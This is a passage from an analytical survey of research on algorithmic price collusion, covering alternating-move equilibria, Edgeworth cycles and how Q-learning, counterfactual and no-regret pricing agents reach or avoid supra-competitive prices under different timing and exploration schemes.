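In the stable-price equilibrium, both sellers end up at the monopoly price of 1/2 and earn 4.5 each per period, which has a present value of 90 at a discount factor of 0.95. A seller that undercuts to 1/3 takes the whole market and earns 8, but the rival responds with 1/6, and the first seller earns nothing in the next period. It then faces a price of 1/6, a position worth 85.5, or 77.2 when discounted over two periods. Undercutting is therefore worth 85.2 in total, 4.8 less than staying at 1/2.

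The price war ends when one seller raises its price to 1/2. That seller sells nothing for one period, and from then on both earn 4.5. Each would rather the other raised its price first, because the seller still at 1/6 has the market to itself for that period. At a discount factor of 0.95, a seller facing a price of 1/6 stays at 1/6 with probability 0.46 and otherwise returns to 1/2.

This is a reward-punishment strategy, although each seller responds only to its rival's current price. In the Calvano experiment, sellers needed a record of the last round to punish a price cut. Here the cut is still in force when the rival's turn comes, so the rival can respond to it without that record.

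Prices other than the monopoly price can also be stable, but not very low ones. Maskin and Tirole prove that if sellers are patient and the price grid is fine, any stable price yields at least four-sevenths of the monopoly profit. At a lower price, a seller could raise its price well above its rival's and recover its losses while prices came back down. They also show that if sellers can renegotiate after a price cut, and will abandon a price war when another equilibrium is better for both, the only symmetric equilibrium that survives has a stable monopoly price.

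Firms can also end up alternating without being required to, as they did when Maskin and Tirole let them choose when to move but kept each price binding for a short time.

### Edgeworth cycles

The last column of the table produces a repeating pattern that economists call an Edgeworth cycle. Sellers undercut each other step by step until the price reaches cost, then one of them jumps back to a high price and the undercutting starts again. Francis Edgeworth described this pattern in 1925 for firms with limited capacity, and Maskin and Tirole obtain it without any capacity limit.

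Suppose seller A jumps from 0 to 5/6. Seller B answers with 2/3, A with 1/2, B with 1/3, A with 1/6 and B with 0. Over these six periods, A earns 9 + 5 = 14 and B earns 8 + 8 = 16. Both gain from the jump, but the seller that jumps gains less, so each has a reason to wait at 0 for the other to jump. If the sellers are very patient, each stays at 0 with a probability of about 0.3 on each turn there. Including these waits, total profit averages about 4.7 per period out of a possible 9. Maskin and Tirole prove that in a symmetric equilibrium of this type, patient sellers always make at least half of the monopoly profit on average.

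In the same market, a seller facing a price of 1/2 matches it in one equilibrium and undercuts it in the other, only because it expects different behavior from its rival. In the cycle, the seller undercuts because it expects its rival to undercut anyway. Maskin and Tirole remark that "mistrust is a self-justifying attitude". Taking turns rules out persistent pricing at cost but still allows a wide range of outcomes.

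### Q-learners in the turn-taking market

An equilibrium analysis does not explain how sellers would arrive at these reactions. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, tested whether Q-learners could discover them by trial and error, using the same market with the same seven prices. A seller's state *s* is its rival's current price. Because the price *p* that it sets lasts two periods, the learning rule counts the profit from both:

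$$Q(p,s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(p,s) + \alpha\left[\pi(p,s) + \delta\,\pi(p,s') + \delta^2 \max_{p'} Q(p',s')\right]$$

Here *s′* is the price the rival sets in response. The learning rate was 0.3 and the discount factor 0.95. Each run lasted 500,000 periods, and the exploration rate fell from 100 percent at the start to 0.1 percent by the halfway point.

In Klein's model, the sellers alternate moves, but both keep learning throughout. Each seller revises one of the 49 entries in its table on its turn, so the revisions also alternate, but neither seller holds its strategy fixed long enough for the other to work out a reply to it. The experiment is therefore evidence about the timing of moves, not about what happens when agents take turns learning.

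Klein ran the simulation 1,000 times. In 667 runs the sellers reached a collusive equilibrium, which Klein defines as one where profits are above a competitive benchmark and neither seller could do better against the other's final strategy. In 241 of these they charged the monopoly price. Klein then forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs. The rival undercut it, and the seller that cut first lost money overall. After a few periods, one seller jumped back to the monopoly price, as in a single Edgeworth cycle.

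These sellers did not need to remember their own past prices. When Klein let them do so, average profits rose moderately, but the sellers took longer to learn and reached an equilibrium less often. Leaving out that memory also keeps the table of values much smaller. With the 15 prices of the Calvano experiment, it would have 225 entries instead of 3,375. Taking turns may therefore make punishment easier to learn.

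With 25 prices instead of seven, the sellers almost never reached an equilibrium. They usually fell into Edgeworth cycles, and average profits stayed above the benchmark. Q-learners settle on one action in each state and cannot randomise as Maskin and Tirole's sellers do at the bottom of a cycle, so in each run the same seller always made the costly jump back to a higher price. Its rival profited from this and often earned at least as much as it would have under a shared monopoly. The seller that jumped could have done better against its rival's strategy, so its behaviour was partly a failure to optimise.

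Klein suggests, but did not test in simulation, that requiring firms in this market to change their prices at exactly the same time could prevent collusion, provided they cannot react to past prices. This rule would remove the means of punishment, but it would not prevent coupling, which Banchio and Mantegazza found in memoryless sellers that moved simultaneously.

### Many outcomes behind one average

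In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) reran Klein's seven-price experiment 1,000 times and sorted the runs by their final prices. Siegieda also tried two variations. In the first, one seller could not see its rival's price and had to learn a single price for all situations. In the second, one seller knew its own last price as well as its rival's.

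| Final price | Profit per seller | Both see the rival's price | One seller sees nothing | One seller also knows its own last price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.111 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 1/2 (monopoly) | 0.125 | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| 1/3 | 0.111 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| 1/6 | 0.069 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Edgeworth cycle | about 0.095 | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |

In the original experiment, profit averaged 0.109 per seller, but pricing varied widely between runs. The most common outcome was a stable price of 1/3, below the monopoly price. In nearly 30 percent of runs, the sellers kept undercutting each other, which might look like healthy competition to a regulator, but they raised the price again well before it reached cost.

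Siegieda concludes that differences in memory stabilise collusion. The differences did make prices more stable, since cycles became rare or disappeared. But when one seller could see nothing, three-quarters of the runs ended at a price of 1/6. Siegieda classes this price as slightly supra-competitive because it yields a little more profit than Klein's benchmark of 0.061, the profit from the most competitive Edgeworth cycle. By the one-shot standard, 1/6 is competitive, because a seller whose rival charges 1/6 gains nothing by charging less or more.

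The collusion index, measured from the profit at 1/6, is about 0.71 in the original experiment, 0.21 when one seller sees nothing, and 0.85 when one seller also knows its own last price. Siegieda writes that prices are higher when one seller sees nothing than in the original experiment, but the reported distribution implies the opposite. The fall from 0.71 to 0.21 fits Maskin and Tirole's explanation that a seller gains from committing to a high price for two periods only if its rival can see the price and respond.

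### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

A firm can also commit to a price by being slow to change it. If it changes its prices once a day and its rival changes them every hour, it cannot react to the rival until the next day, and both firms know it. Brown and MacKay (2023) model such markets in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. In Klein's summary, firms that can choose how often to reprice choose different frequencies. The slower firm becomes a price leader and the faster one a follower, and both earn more than if they set prices simultaneously.

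The market that Hansen and colleagues simulated, with its Nash price of 0.40 and monopoly price of 0.80, can illustrate the mechanism. A seller's most profitable response to a rival's price of *p* is 0.267 + *p*/3, so if the slow seller raises its price by three cents, the fast seller will raise its own by one cent. The slow seller then loses fewer customers than it would if the fast seller's price stayed the same, which makes a higher price worthwhile. The slow seller's most profitable price is 0.457, and the fast seller responds with 0.419. The slow seller earns 0.146 and the fast one 0.158, compared with 0.144 each at the Nash price.

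The fast seller in this example charges whatever is most profitable at the moment, and the slow seller takes that into account. Neither threatens the other. The price increase is small compared with the gap to the monopoly price, but it does not depend on patience, memory or a lucky coincidence in exploration. Brown and MacKay also found patterns consistent with their model in online retail data. But the firms in their model, like those in Maskin and Tirole's, know everything they need from the start and do not learn.

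Salcedo (2015) comes closer to agents that take turns learning. In that model, each firm commits to a pricing program for a short time, and from time to time a firm decodes its rival's program and adjusts its own. Under certain conditions, collusion is then inevitable. Decoding is difficult because firms do not normally have access to each other's software, and Klein notes that it could count as illegal communication.

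### When only one firm has started to learn

A firm can discover its rival's pricing rule without reading the code if it experiments for long enough and the rule does not change. Xu's *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals* studies a market in which two firms begin with simple rules that set a price based on the rival's last price. One firm then switches to a learning algorithm while the other keeps its rule, which makes this a single turn of alternating training. Both firms still set their prices simultaneously in each period.

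Xu assumes that the fixed rule never sets a price above the rival's and never cuts its price in response to an increase. A patient learner that works out the rule will then settle on the price that earns it the most once the rule has responded, which is the same calculation the slow seller makes in the previous example. Xu proves that neither firm's price will be lower than before.

Xu also tested the prediction with Q-learning in the standard market, where the Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The learner reached the predicted price in all 1,000 sessions with each of four rules. The table gives each seller's collusion index.

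| The rival's fixed rule | Learner's final price | Rival's final price | Learner's index | Rival's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the most profitable reply to the learner's last price | 1.70 | 1.59 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Go one step below the learner's last price | 1.93 | 1.89 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Charge the monopoly price if the learner just did, otherwise the Nash price | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
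| Match the learner's last price, up to 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With the first two rules, prices started at the Nash level and rose once the learner arrived. The firm that had done nothing gained more than the learner, because it undercut the learner's high price and took more customers. With the other two rules, prices could already have been as high before anyone learned, so they did not necessarily rise.

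Surprisingly, the undercutting rule did not cause a lasting price war, although the learner's prices fell at first. The rival stays only one step below whatever the learner charges, so a low price gives the learner no lasting gain, while a high price raises both prices.

The learner has to be patient for this to work fully. When Xu lowered the discount factor to 0.5, the learner stopped at a price of about 1.70 against the undercutting rule and about 1.55 against the rule that charges the most profitable reply, both still above the Nash price. The results against the other two rules did not change.

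A serious objection to this result is that it depends on the rival's rule staying fixed. A rival that notices its competitor charging 1.93 has little reason to keep pricing just one step lower. If the competitor held its price there, the rival could raise its own index from 1.15 to about 1.65 by dropping its price to 1.66. High prices that last only until the rival changes its rule would be a weak form of collusion.

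Xu also had the second firm start learning, at five different dates. Prices fell and then recovered to a level that depended on the rule the second firm had abandoned. If the second firm had been charging the most profitable reply, the first firm's index rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9, and the second firm gained little from its own switch. If the second firm had been undercutting by one step, its own index fell by about 0.3. The date of the switch had no clear effect. Both firms were learning after the switch, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if the first firm had stopped learning when the second began.

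The objection is weaker if the second firm does better with its rule than it would with a learning algorithm. Xu points out that each firm may then prefer the other to adopt the algorithm, and a firm that expects its rival to adopt one may deliberately keep its rule. The rule would stay in place unless the firm found a better one.

### Optimising against a learner

High prices can also arise when the first seller never stops learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers a seller that commits to using a no-regret learner, which can keep changing its prices. A second seller then enters the market and looks for the most profitable way to price against that learner.

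In their main model, production is free, the products are identical and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. Buyers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1, while the Nash prices are close to 0. The learner can see how its rival sets prices, and it uses counterfactual updating.

If the second seller always charged the same price, the learner would undercut it and the second seller would earn nothing. It can do much better by choosing its price at random in each round, always from the same distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the best distribution by computer for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They give no general formula for it, but when prices can vary continuously, the following distribution reproduces their results. The second seller's price is at least *p* with probability

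$$\frac{1}{e\,p} \qquad \text{for } \frac{1}{e} \le p \le 1$$

where *e* is about 2.718. The second seller therefore never charges less than 1/*e*, or about 0.37, and charges exactly 1 with probability 1/*e*. The learner sells only when its rival is dearer, and its prospects look like this:

| Learner's price | Probability that the rival is dearer | Learner's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
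| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Lower prices bring the learner more sales, but only enough to make up for the lower price, so it earns the same on average at every price from 0.37 to just below 1. By charging 1 very slightly more often, the second seller can make a price just under 1 the learner's best choice. A no-regret learner must then charge that price in almost every round.

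The second seller now has the cheaper product whenever its random price is below 1, which is 63 percent of the time. Its expected revenue is

$$\int_{1/e}^{1} p \cdot \frac{1}{e\,p^2}\,dp = \frac{1}{e}\int_{1/e}^{1}\frac{dp}{p} = \frac{1}{e}$$

The learner sells in the remaining 37 percent of rounds at a price of almost 1, so it also earns about 1/*e*. Buyers pay an average of 2/*e*, or about 0.74 of the monopoly price. In the computed solution with 100 prices, all prices from 0.36 to 0.98 were equally good for the learner, which matches the pattern in the table.

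With this kind of distribution, the second seller earns the most when it leaves half of the revenue to the learner. If it charges at least *p* with probability *r*/*p*, the learner earns *r* and the second seller earns *r* ln(1/*r*), which is highest at *r* = 1/*e*, where the two earn the same. With *r* = 0.1, the second seller would earn only 0.23, because it would have to charge low prices most of the time to keep the learner's revenue that low. With *r* = 0.6, it would earn 0.31, because it would too often charge 1 and lose the sale.

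Prices can rise even if the second seller does not find the best distribution. If it chose every price between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the learner would settle on 1/2 and earn 1/4, the second seller would earn 1/8, and buyers would pay an average of 0.375. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a share of monopoly revenue that does not shrink to zero as the price grid becomes finer. However, the guaranteed shares are very small, at about 1 percent of monopoly revenue when the second seller prices at random. The figure of 0.74 comes from the numerical work. The theorem extends to markets where the more expensive seller keeps some customers, provided that customers are sensitive enough to price.

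The second seller cannot be threatening the learner, because it ignores everything the learner does, so this is not collusion under Harrington's definition. It is not spurious collusion either, since neither seller is overlooking a profitable price cut. Such cases are hard to dismiss as mistakes that firms would soon correct, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that the idea of algorithmic collusion may have to include them.

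The example is less clear as evidence about timing. The second seller gains by anticipating how the learner will respond, which it could not do if it treated the learner's current price as permanent. Going second lets it study a program that is already running. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that the order is not essential. They consider a learner with a stricter guarantee, under which it could not have gained even by replacing every use of one price with another. When this learner faces a seller that draws its prices from a suitable fixed distribution, each program is almost a best response to the other, among all possible programs. If two firms chose these programs at the same time, neither would gain much by changing. The difference between the firms' programs matters more than the order, since prices become competitive when both run common types of no-regret learner.

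## The case that the schedule is secondary to what agents observe and how they explore

The arguments about simultaneous and alternating training mostly vary what a learner's rival is doing. Other researchers have instead varied the learner itself, with both sellers learning in every round. They have obtained prices ranging from the competitive level to nearly the monopoly level, depending on what the sellers can observe and how they explore.

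These results show that the learner matters a great deal, but they don't show that the schedule matters little. Showing that would require results that hold regardless of when each agent learns, and such results exist for some kinds of learner.

### Learning from prices that nobody charged

Asker and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. In their market, the unit cost is 2, the monopoly price is 10, and the cheaper seller serves everyone. Neither seller remembers past prices or considers future profit. Each always charges the price to which it currently assigns the highest value, and these values start as random numbers between 10 and 20, although a seller can never earn more than 8.

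An ordinary Q-learner that charges $p_i$ while its rival charges $p_j$ revises a single value:

$$Q(p_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(p_i) + \alpha\,\pi(p_i, p_j)$$

With counterfactual updating, the seller revises the value of every price *p* in the same round, using the profit it would have earned there:

$$Q(p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(p) + \alpha\,\pi(p, p_j) \qquad \text{for every } p$$

The learning rate α was 0.1 in both cases. In 1,000 runs, the ordinary learners settled at a median price of 8.39, a collusion index of about 0.8. Their lowest final price was 4.65, so no run ended in competition. The counterfactual learners always ended at one of the two Nash prices, 2.03 and 2.13, and took about a hundred rounds instead of several thousand.

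The ordinary learners end up at such high prices because they can settle on a high price sooner than on a low one. At first, every price earns less than the value a seller assigns to it, so the values fall and the sellers keep switching. They stop when both charge the same price and the profit from sharing the market exceeds the value of every other price. At a price of 3, each seller earns 0.5, so the values of the other 99 prices would all have to fall below 0.5 before the sellers stopped. At 8.4, each earns 3.2, and the other values fall below 3.2 much sooner.

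A seller that has stopped at 8.4 could nearly double its profit by charging 8.3. But its estimated value for 8.3 dates from earlier rounds, when the rival was often cheaper and the seller sold nothing, and it never tries that price again. With counterfactual updating, the estimate would climb towards 6.3 and the seller would soon undercut its rival. Asker and colleagues prove that, for any demand function, counterfactual learners that optimise only current profit can stay permanently only at a Nash equilibrium. Ordinary learners whose starting values are varied enough could end up at any price on the grid.

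Firms in this market have a reason to choose the crude learner. A single counterfactual learner is enough to bring both sellers down to the competitive price, so a firm never does worse by choosing the crude version, and does much better if its rival has chosen it too. Adding competitors is a more reliable remedy. With three ordinary learners the median price was 2.84, and with five, only 12 percent of runs ended above the Nash price.

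### Rough counterfactuals and patient sellers

Real firms often lack the information that exact counterfactuals require. Asker and colleagues therefore tried a seller that knows only its own costs, its own sales, and that demand does not rise with price. If it charges 6 and sells nothing, it infers that it would have sold nothing at any higher price, so it lowers the values it assigns to all those prices by a tenth. If it charges 6 and serves the whole market, it infers that a price of 5 would have earned at least 3, so it raises its value for 5 if it was below 3.

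This small piece of knowledge lowered final prices to between 2.03 and 3.84. Random exploration lowered them less. In one version, the sellers still chose a random price in 40 percent of rounds at the end of a 10,000-round exploration phase, and the median final price was 4.15.

The results change when sellers remember the last round's prices and value future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. This version has only 25 possible prices, and its highest Nash price is 2.51.

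| Sellers | Ordinary learners | Know only that demand does not rise with price | Full counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no memory, current profit only | 8.39 | between 2.03 and 3.84 | 2.13 |
| Two, with memory, patient | 10.00 | 7.50 | 6.25 |
| Three, with memory, patient | 9.17 | not tested | 3.34 |

*Median final prices, except where the table gives a range.*

Counterfactual updating still lowers prices, but two patient sellers now stay about halfway between competition and monopoly. A seller can calculate what a price cut would have earned it today, but must rely on its table's value for the situation after the cut to estimate what would have followed. If nobody cuts, the sellers never visit that situation and never correct the value. A low value deters a price cut just as an expected punishment would, even if it is only left over from early trial and error. When the sellers also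 explored at random for the first ten million rounds, the median fell from 6.25 to 4.59.

Punishment explains only part of the high prices among ordinary learners. On the 25-price grid, their median price was 8.34 without memory, 8.75 with memory but no concern for the future, and 10 with both. Even without any means or motive to retaliate, the sellers set prices most of the way from the Nash price up to the monopoly price.

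### Why equal learning speeds end coupling

The two-price market shows why counterfactuals work so well on memoryless sellers. Let *D* be a seller's value for the low price minus its value for the high price. The low price always earns exactly 1 more, so if the seller revises both values in every round at a learning rate of 0.1, the gap changes as follows:

$$D \leftarrow 0.9\,D + 0.1 \times 1$$

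The gap approaches 1 from any starting point. The rival's price does not appear in the equation, so the schedule is irrelevant for this learner, as it makes no difference whether the rival is learning, frozen or choosing at random.

An ordinary seller seldom updates its value for the price it does not favour, so its two values reflect different periods of the rival's behaviour. The rival's influence therefore does not cancel out, which allows coupling.

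In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza prove a general version. They define an action's relative learning rate as the learning rate for that action divided by the sum of the rates for all actions:

$$RLR(a) = \frac{\alpha_a}{\sum_{a'} \alpha_{a'}}$$

If every action has the same relative rate, the agent learns its dominant strategy against any number of opponents, whatever algorithms they use. The opponents must keep trying every action occasionally, unless the dominant strategy is strictly better against everything they might do.

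Most pricing games have no dominant strategy, so Banchio and Mantegazza extend the result to games that players can solve by discarding bad actions one at a time. In the market with a monopoly price of 10, charging 10 is never better than charging 9.90, so both sellers drop it. Once neither charges 10, 9.90 is never better than 9.80, and so on down to the Nash prices. Unlike the result for dominant strategies, this one holds only if all the sellers learn at equal speeds. They must also explore rarely enough that their random choices do not change which price is better.

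Both theorems describe the average path of learning rather than every random run. They cover agents that keep a single value for each action, not sellers that react to past prices, so the median of 6.25 for patient counterfactual learners does not contradict them. Equal learning speeds end coupling but do not rule out collusion based on memory.

### Whether exploration is to blame instead

The findings of Asker and colleagues cast doubt on earlier research. The sellers in the 2020 Calvano experiment were also ordinary Q-learners, so they too may have kept prices high only because they had not discovered that undercutting would pay. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that this failure came from how the sellers explored, not from the missing counterfactuals.

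The sellers in the 2020 experiment explored at random instead of relying on very high starting values. Each price had a neutral starting value, equal to the average profit it would earn against a rival choosing at random. The reply compares the two methods in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 possible prices. All the sellers were ordinary learners, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

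Without memory, the sellers that explored at random almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest price above cost, and never ended more than one step higher. The sellers with high starting values ended well above cost. With memory of the last round, the sellers that explored at random still competed when their discount factor, the weight they put on future profit, was low. Their prices rose with the discount factor until they earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. The sellers with high starting values charged high prices even at a discount factor close to zero, which is too low for the threat of future punishment to have influenced them.

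In the 2023 version of the reply, Calvano and colleagues add the results of forced price cuts. Sellers that explored at random punished a cut, but those with high starting values did not, at least when they had no memory or hardly valued the future.

The reply is right on its main point, that learning only from one's own prices does not by itself produce high prices. The high prices depend on the discount factor, as one would expect if punishment sustained them. The reply also explains why adding random exploration lowered prices only partway in the experiments of Asker and colleagues, where sellers kept their high starting values.

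It is less convincing as a general account of spurious collusion. The 2023 version says that the problem "seems to be due to a specific mode of exploration", but memoryless agents can also reach high prices in other ways. Calvano and colleagues themselves discuss a 2008 experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which agents explored at random and still failed to learn to compete, and suggest that the exploration faded too quickly to prevent this. Bichler and colleagues cite more recent work by Xavier Lambin that found high prices among Q-learners without memory.

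In reply, the 2023 version also accepts that counterfactual learners are less prone to spurious collusion, but objects that they no longer learn unaided, because someone has to tell them how the market works. It treats the high prices that patient counterfactual learners reach as further evidence of genuine collusion. That is doubtful because some of those prices may depend on values that the sellers never corrected.

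Researchers also disagree about what counts as punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) traces the "genuine" label to two pieces of evidence, the response to a forced price cut and the dependence on the discount factor. Repeated-game theory has a more exact standard. In economist Dilip Abreu's scheme, a seller that fails to carry out its part of a punishment triggers a new one. Forcing a single price cut does not test for this, because both sellers follow their own strategies afterward. Calvano and colleagues also acknowledge a puzzling finding by Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin that the sellers from the 2020 experiment punish price increases as well as cuts. They still consider this genuine collusion, since a strategy of pricing low forever after any departure would also punish increases.

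The distinction affects what a regulator could do. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts that the learned strategies are punishment schemes and proposes detecting and dismantling the punishments instead of targeting high prices directly. This might work on the sellers in the 2020 experiment. It would not work on the memoryless sellers that settled at 8.39, because they have no punishments to dismantle.

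### Learners with a regret guarantee

Some learning algorithms come with guarantees that make competition provable. The most useful guarantee for pricing is that the algorithm is mean-based, meaning that it rarely chooses an action whose average payoff is clearly worse than another's. Let $\bar u_t(a)$ be the average profit that price *a* would have earned over all the rounds before round *t*, given what the rival actually charged. A mean-based learner has a tolerance $\gamma_t$ that shrinks to zero, such that

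$$\bar u_t(a') - \bar u_t(a) > \gamma_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{choose } a) \le \gamma_t$$

In the two-price market, the low price's average is always 1 higher than the high price's. Once the tolerance is below 1, the probability that the learner charges the high price shrinks to zero, whatever its rival does.

The average covers every round, including those in which the seller charged a different price, but the seller can estimate it without seeing the rival's price. Exp3, a widely used algorithm, does this by giving more weight to results from prices it seldom chooses. If it had a 5 percent chance of choosing a price, it multiplies the result by 20. The extra weight makes up for having fewer trials, so on average the seller learns about all prices at the same speed.

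A second class, no-swap-regret learners, satisfies a stricter version of the no-regret condition. Ordinary regret compares the learner's profit with that of the best single price. Swap regret compares it with the profit from any rule *f* that replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged 8, charge 7 instead":

$$\max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_t(f(a_t)) - u_t(a_t) \right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the price the seller charged in round *t* and $u_t$ gives the profit from each price in that round. The learner qualifies if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

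The ordinary no-regret condition is too weak to guarantee competition. In the Arunachaleswaran market, the monopoly price is 1. If both sellers charge the same random price in each round, drawn from the distribution that the second seller used there, the price averages 0.74 and each seller earns 0.37. No fixed price would earn a seller more against this distribution, so neither has any regret, even though prices are close to the monopoly level.

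Both of the stronger conditions rule this out. A seller could nearly double its profit by slightly lowering whatever price it was about to charge, so its swap regret is large. A mean-based learner would abandon the price of 1, because always charging 1 would earn only 0.18 on average. The next price down would then be the worst of those left, and learners would abandon the high prices one after another.

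Bichler and colleagues prove that if all sellers use mean-based algorithms, the share of rounds in which they charge prices that survive this kind of elimination approaches 100 percent. Every surviving price is either the Nash price or next to it in three symmetric markets: one where the cheapest seller takes every customer, one with linear demand, and the standard market from the Calvano experiment. The theorem allows for random noise in profits and for sellers that start at different times. For no-swap-regret learners, they cite earlier results that lead to the Nash price in the market where the cheapest seller takes every customer.

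The theorem requires every seller to use a learner of this kind, since a later entrant that optimises against a single no-regret learner can hold prices high. It treats each round as a separate game, so it does not cover strategies that respond to past prices. It also describes only long-run behaviour and does not specify how long the run must be.

Bichler and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with algorithms the theorem does not cover. Pairs of sellers chose among 21 prices for 250,000 rounds in five markets, two of which had sellers with different costs or product quality. The algorithms were UCB, ε-greedy with a constant exploration rate, a version of Exp3, and Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess of each price's profit from its current beliefs and charges the price with the highest guess. Only UCB paired with itself produced prices clearly above the competitive level,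 and even these fluctuated erratically and varied widely between runs. Pairs of different algorithms ended at or near the Nash price. In a further experiment, however, two different versions of UCB colluded noticeably, so algorithms need not be identical to collude.

When Bichler and colleagues repeated the Calvano experiment with Q-learners that remember the last round, prices rose late and abruptly, probably once exploration had become rare enough. They suspect this fading exploration explains why these sellers collude while their ε-greedy sellers, which explore at a constant rate, do not. Memory is the other difference between the two groups, but Lambin's results suggest that Q-learners can reach high prices without it.

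The strongest challenge to the competitive view came from a more realistic simulation based on the US breakfast cereal market, with 24 products from five firms. In one version, about half of the Thompson sampling runs ended with high prices. Bichler and colleagues suggest that learning may be slow in such a complicated market. If so, customers could pay high prices for a long time before the sellers learned to compete.

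### Learning from old experience

Learners can also differ in which past rounds they learn from. With experience replay, an agent stores each round and updates its values from a selection of stored rounds instead of only the latest one. Han (2021), in *Understanding Algorithmic Collusion with Experience Replay*, found that Q-learning sellers ended up near the competitive price when they sampled stored rounds at random. High prices returned when the sampling favoured recent rounds.

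A likely reason is that randomly selected rounds come from many stages of the rival's learning. When two sellers both learn from the latest round, they respond to the same event at the same time, which helps them move together. If each learns from a different mix of old rounds, their values are less likely to rise and fall together.

This supports the view that the learner's design can decide the outcome under a single schedule. But it also makes the learner's design harder to separate from the schedule. A seller that learns from old rounds is partly responding to earlier versions of its rival, as it would in population training with stored past opponents, even though the timing of the sellers' updates has not changed.

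### When the learner stays the same

Asker and colleagues found that prices depended on the sellers' training history as well as on the design of the learner. They trained pairs of patient sellers with memory in a market with a monopoly price of 10, then matched each seller with one from another pair and let them play 10,000 rounds without further learning. The average price fell from 9.08 to about 4.7 among ordinary learners, and from 3.91 to about 3.1 among counterfactual learners.

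Starting times can matter even for learners that normally compete. Bichler and colleagues let one seller learn alone in the standard market for 50,000 rounds before a second one joined, with both using either Exp3 or Thompson sampling. The first seller learned to charge a high price and began cutting it as soon as its rival arrived, but prices had not fully fallen to the competitive level when the run ended 200,000 rounds later. The theorem for mean-based learners implies that a late start makes no difference in the end, but a real program may never reach that level, because the first seller, while alone, can push the probability of charging a low price so close to zero that the computer treats it as zero.

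In this case the first seller began alone, so its rival's late start also changed what it learned from. Conjeaud and colleagues isolate timing more cleanly by keeping the same Q-learners in the market throughout and changing only the random clocks that determine when each reprices.

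## What happens when only the timing is varied

Conjeaud and colleagues put two Q-learning sellers in the standard market. Each seller changes its price at its own random times, and when the other changes its price, it does so too with probability *q*. Before a seller picks a new price, it updates its value for the old one using its average profit since the last change.

The share of a seller's price changes that coincide with one of its rival's is

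$$\frac{2q}{1+q}$$

which is already two-thirds at *q* = 0.5. At *q* = 0 the sellers never reprice together, but they do not take strict turns as in Klein's model. Either clock is equally likely to ring next, so half the time a seller reprices again before its rival has moved.

In a real market, *q* might be high because each firm's program monitors the other firm's website and reprices when the other firm does, or because the same surges in demand trigger both programs. A platform such as Amazon could choose *q* as part of its design.

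### Sellers without memory

The first sellers had no memory, 20 possible prices and a constant exploration rate. Conjeaud and colleagues averaged 100 runs and counted an index below 0.043 as competitive, because the price grid alone can produce an index that high. The index was close to the competitive level at *q* = 0 and, at any given exploration rate, rose with *q*.

Exploration had a less regular effect. A little more exploration reduced collusion, but a lot more raised the index again, because sellers that pick prices at random often pick high ones. Two sellers choosing entirely at random in this market would have an index of about 0.4 without learning anything.

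Separate clocks interfere with coupling, because the sellers can no longer return to the high price together.

To check this explanation, Conjeaud and colleagues changed the timing in the middle of a run. Two sellers with two possible prices and an exploration rate of 20 percent repriced together 100,000 times, moving between periods of high and low prices. Then *q* dropped from 1 to 0. The sellers kept everything they had learned, but their values for both prices declined and they ended up pricing low most of the time. This is good evidence that timing alone can end coupling, though it comes from a single run that Conjeaud and colleagues describe as representative. They did not try the reverse switch, which would have tested whether joint repricing can also restart coupling.

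### Sellers that watch each other

The other two kinds of seller remember their own last price. One kind also observes the rival's average price since the seller's own last price change, and the other observes the rival's current price. When the sellers always reprice together, the average equals the current price because the rival's price stays constant between changes. Both kinds then match the sellers in the 2020 Calvano experiment.

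These sellers had 15 possible prices and a discount factor of 0.95. Sellers reprice more often at high *q*, so Conjeaud and colleagues made the runs longer at low *q* and slowed the decline in exploration to match. Each seller updated its table about a million times at every value of *q*, and by the end was exploring only about once in 20,000 price changes.

Besides the collusion index, Conjeaud and colleagues wanted to measure punishment without inspecting price charts by eye. They forced one seller to cut its price to a random lower level and recorded the next 30 prices each seller set. They repeated this with sellers that had updated their tables only once, whose reactions were essentially arbitrary. To compare two reactions, they used dynamic time warping, which treats two price paths as similar if they have the same shape, even if one unfolds later or more slowly. A clustering program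 then grouped similar reactions without data on which sellers had been trained. They scored the grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the program separates trained from untrained sellers perfectly and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

| What the seller knows about its rival | Runs | Always repricing together (*q* = 1) | Never repricing together (*q* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
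| Nothing | 100 | Collusion, if exploration is low | Close to competitive |
| Average price since its own last change | 10 per value of *q* | Strong collusion, with a common reaction to price cuts | Index barely above that of random play, hardly any common reaction |
| Current price | 10 per value of *q* | The same as in the row above | Index still very high, with a common reaction to price cuts |

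The samples behind the last two rows are small. The main text mentions ten price cuts per run, but the appendix gives five, which makes 50 reactions from trained sellers at each value of *q*. These reactions come from only ten pairs of sellers, so they are not all independent.

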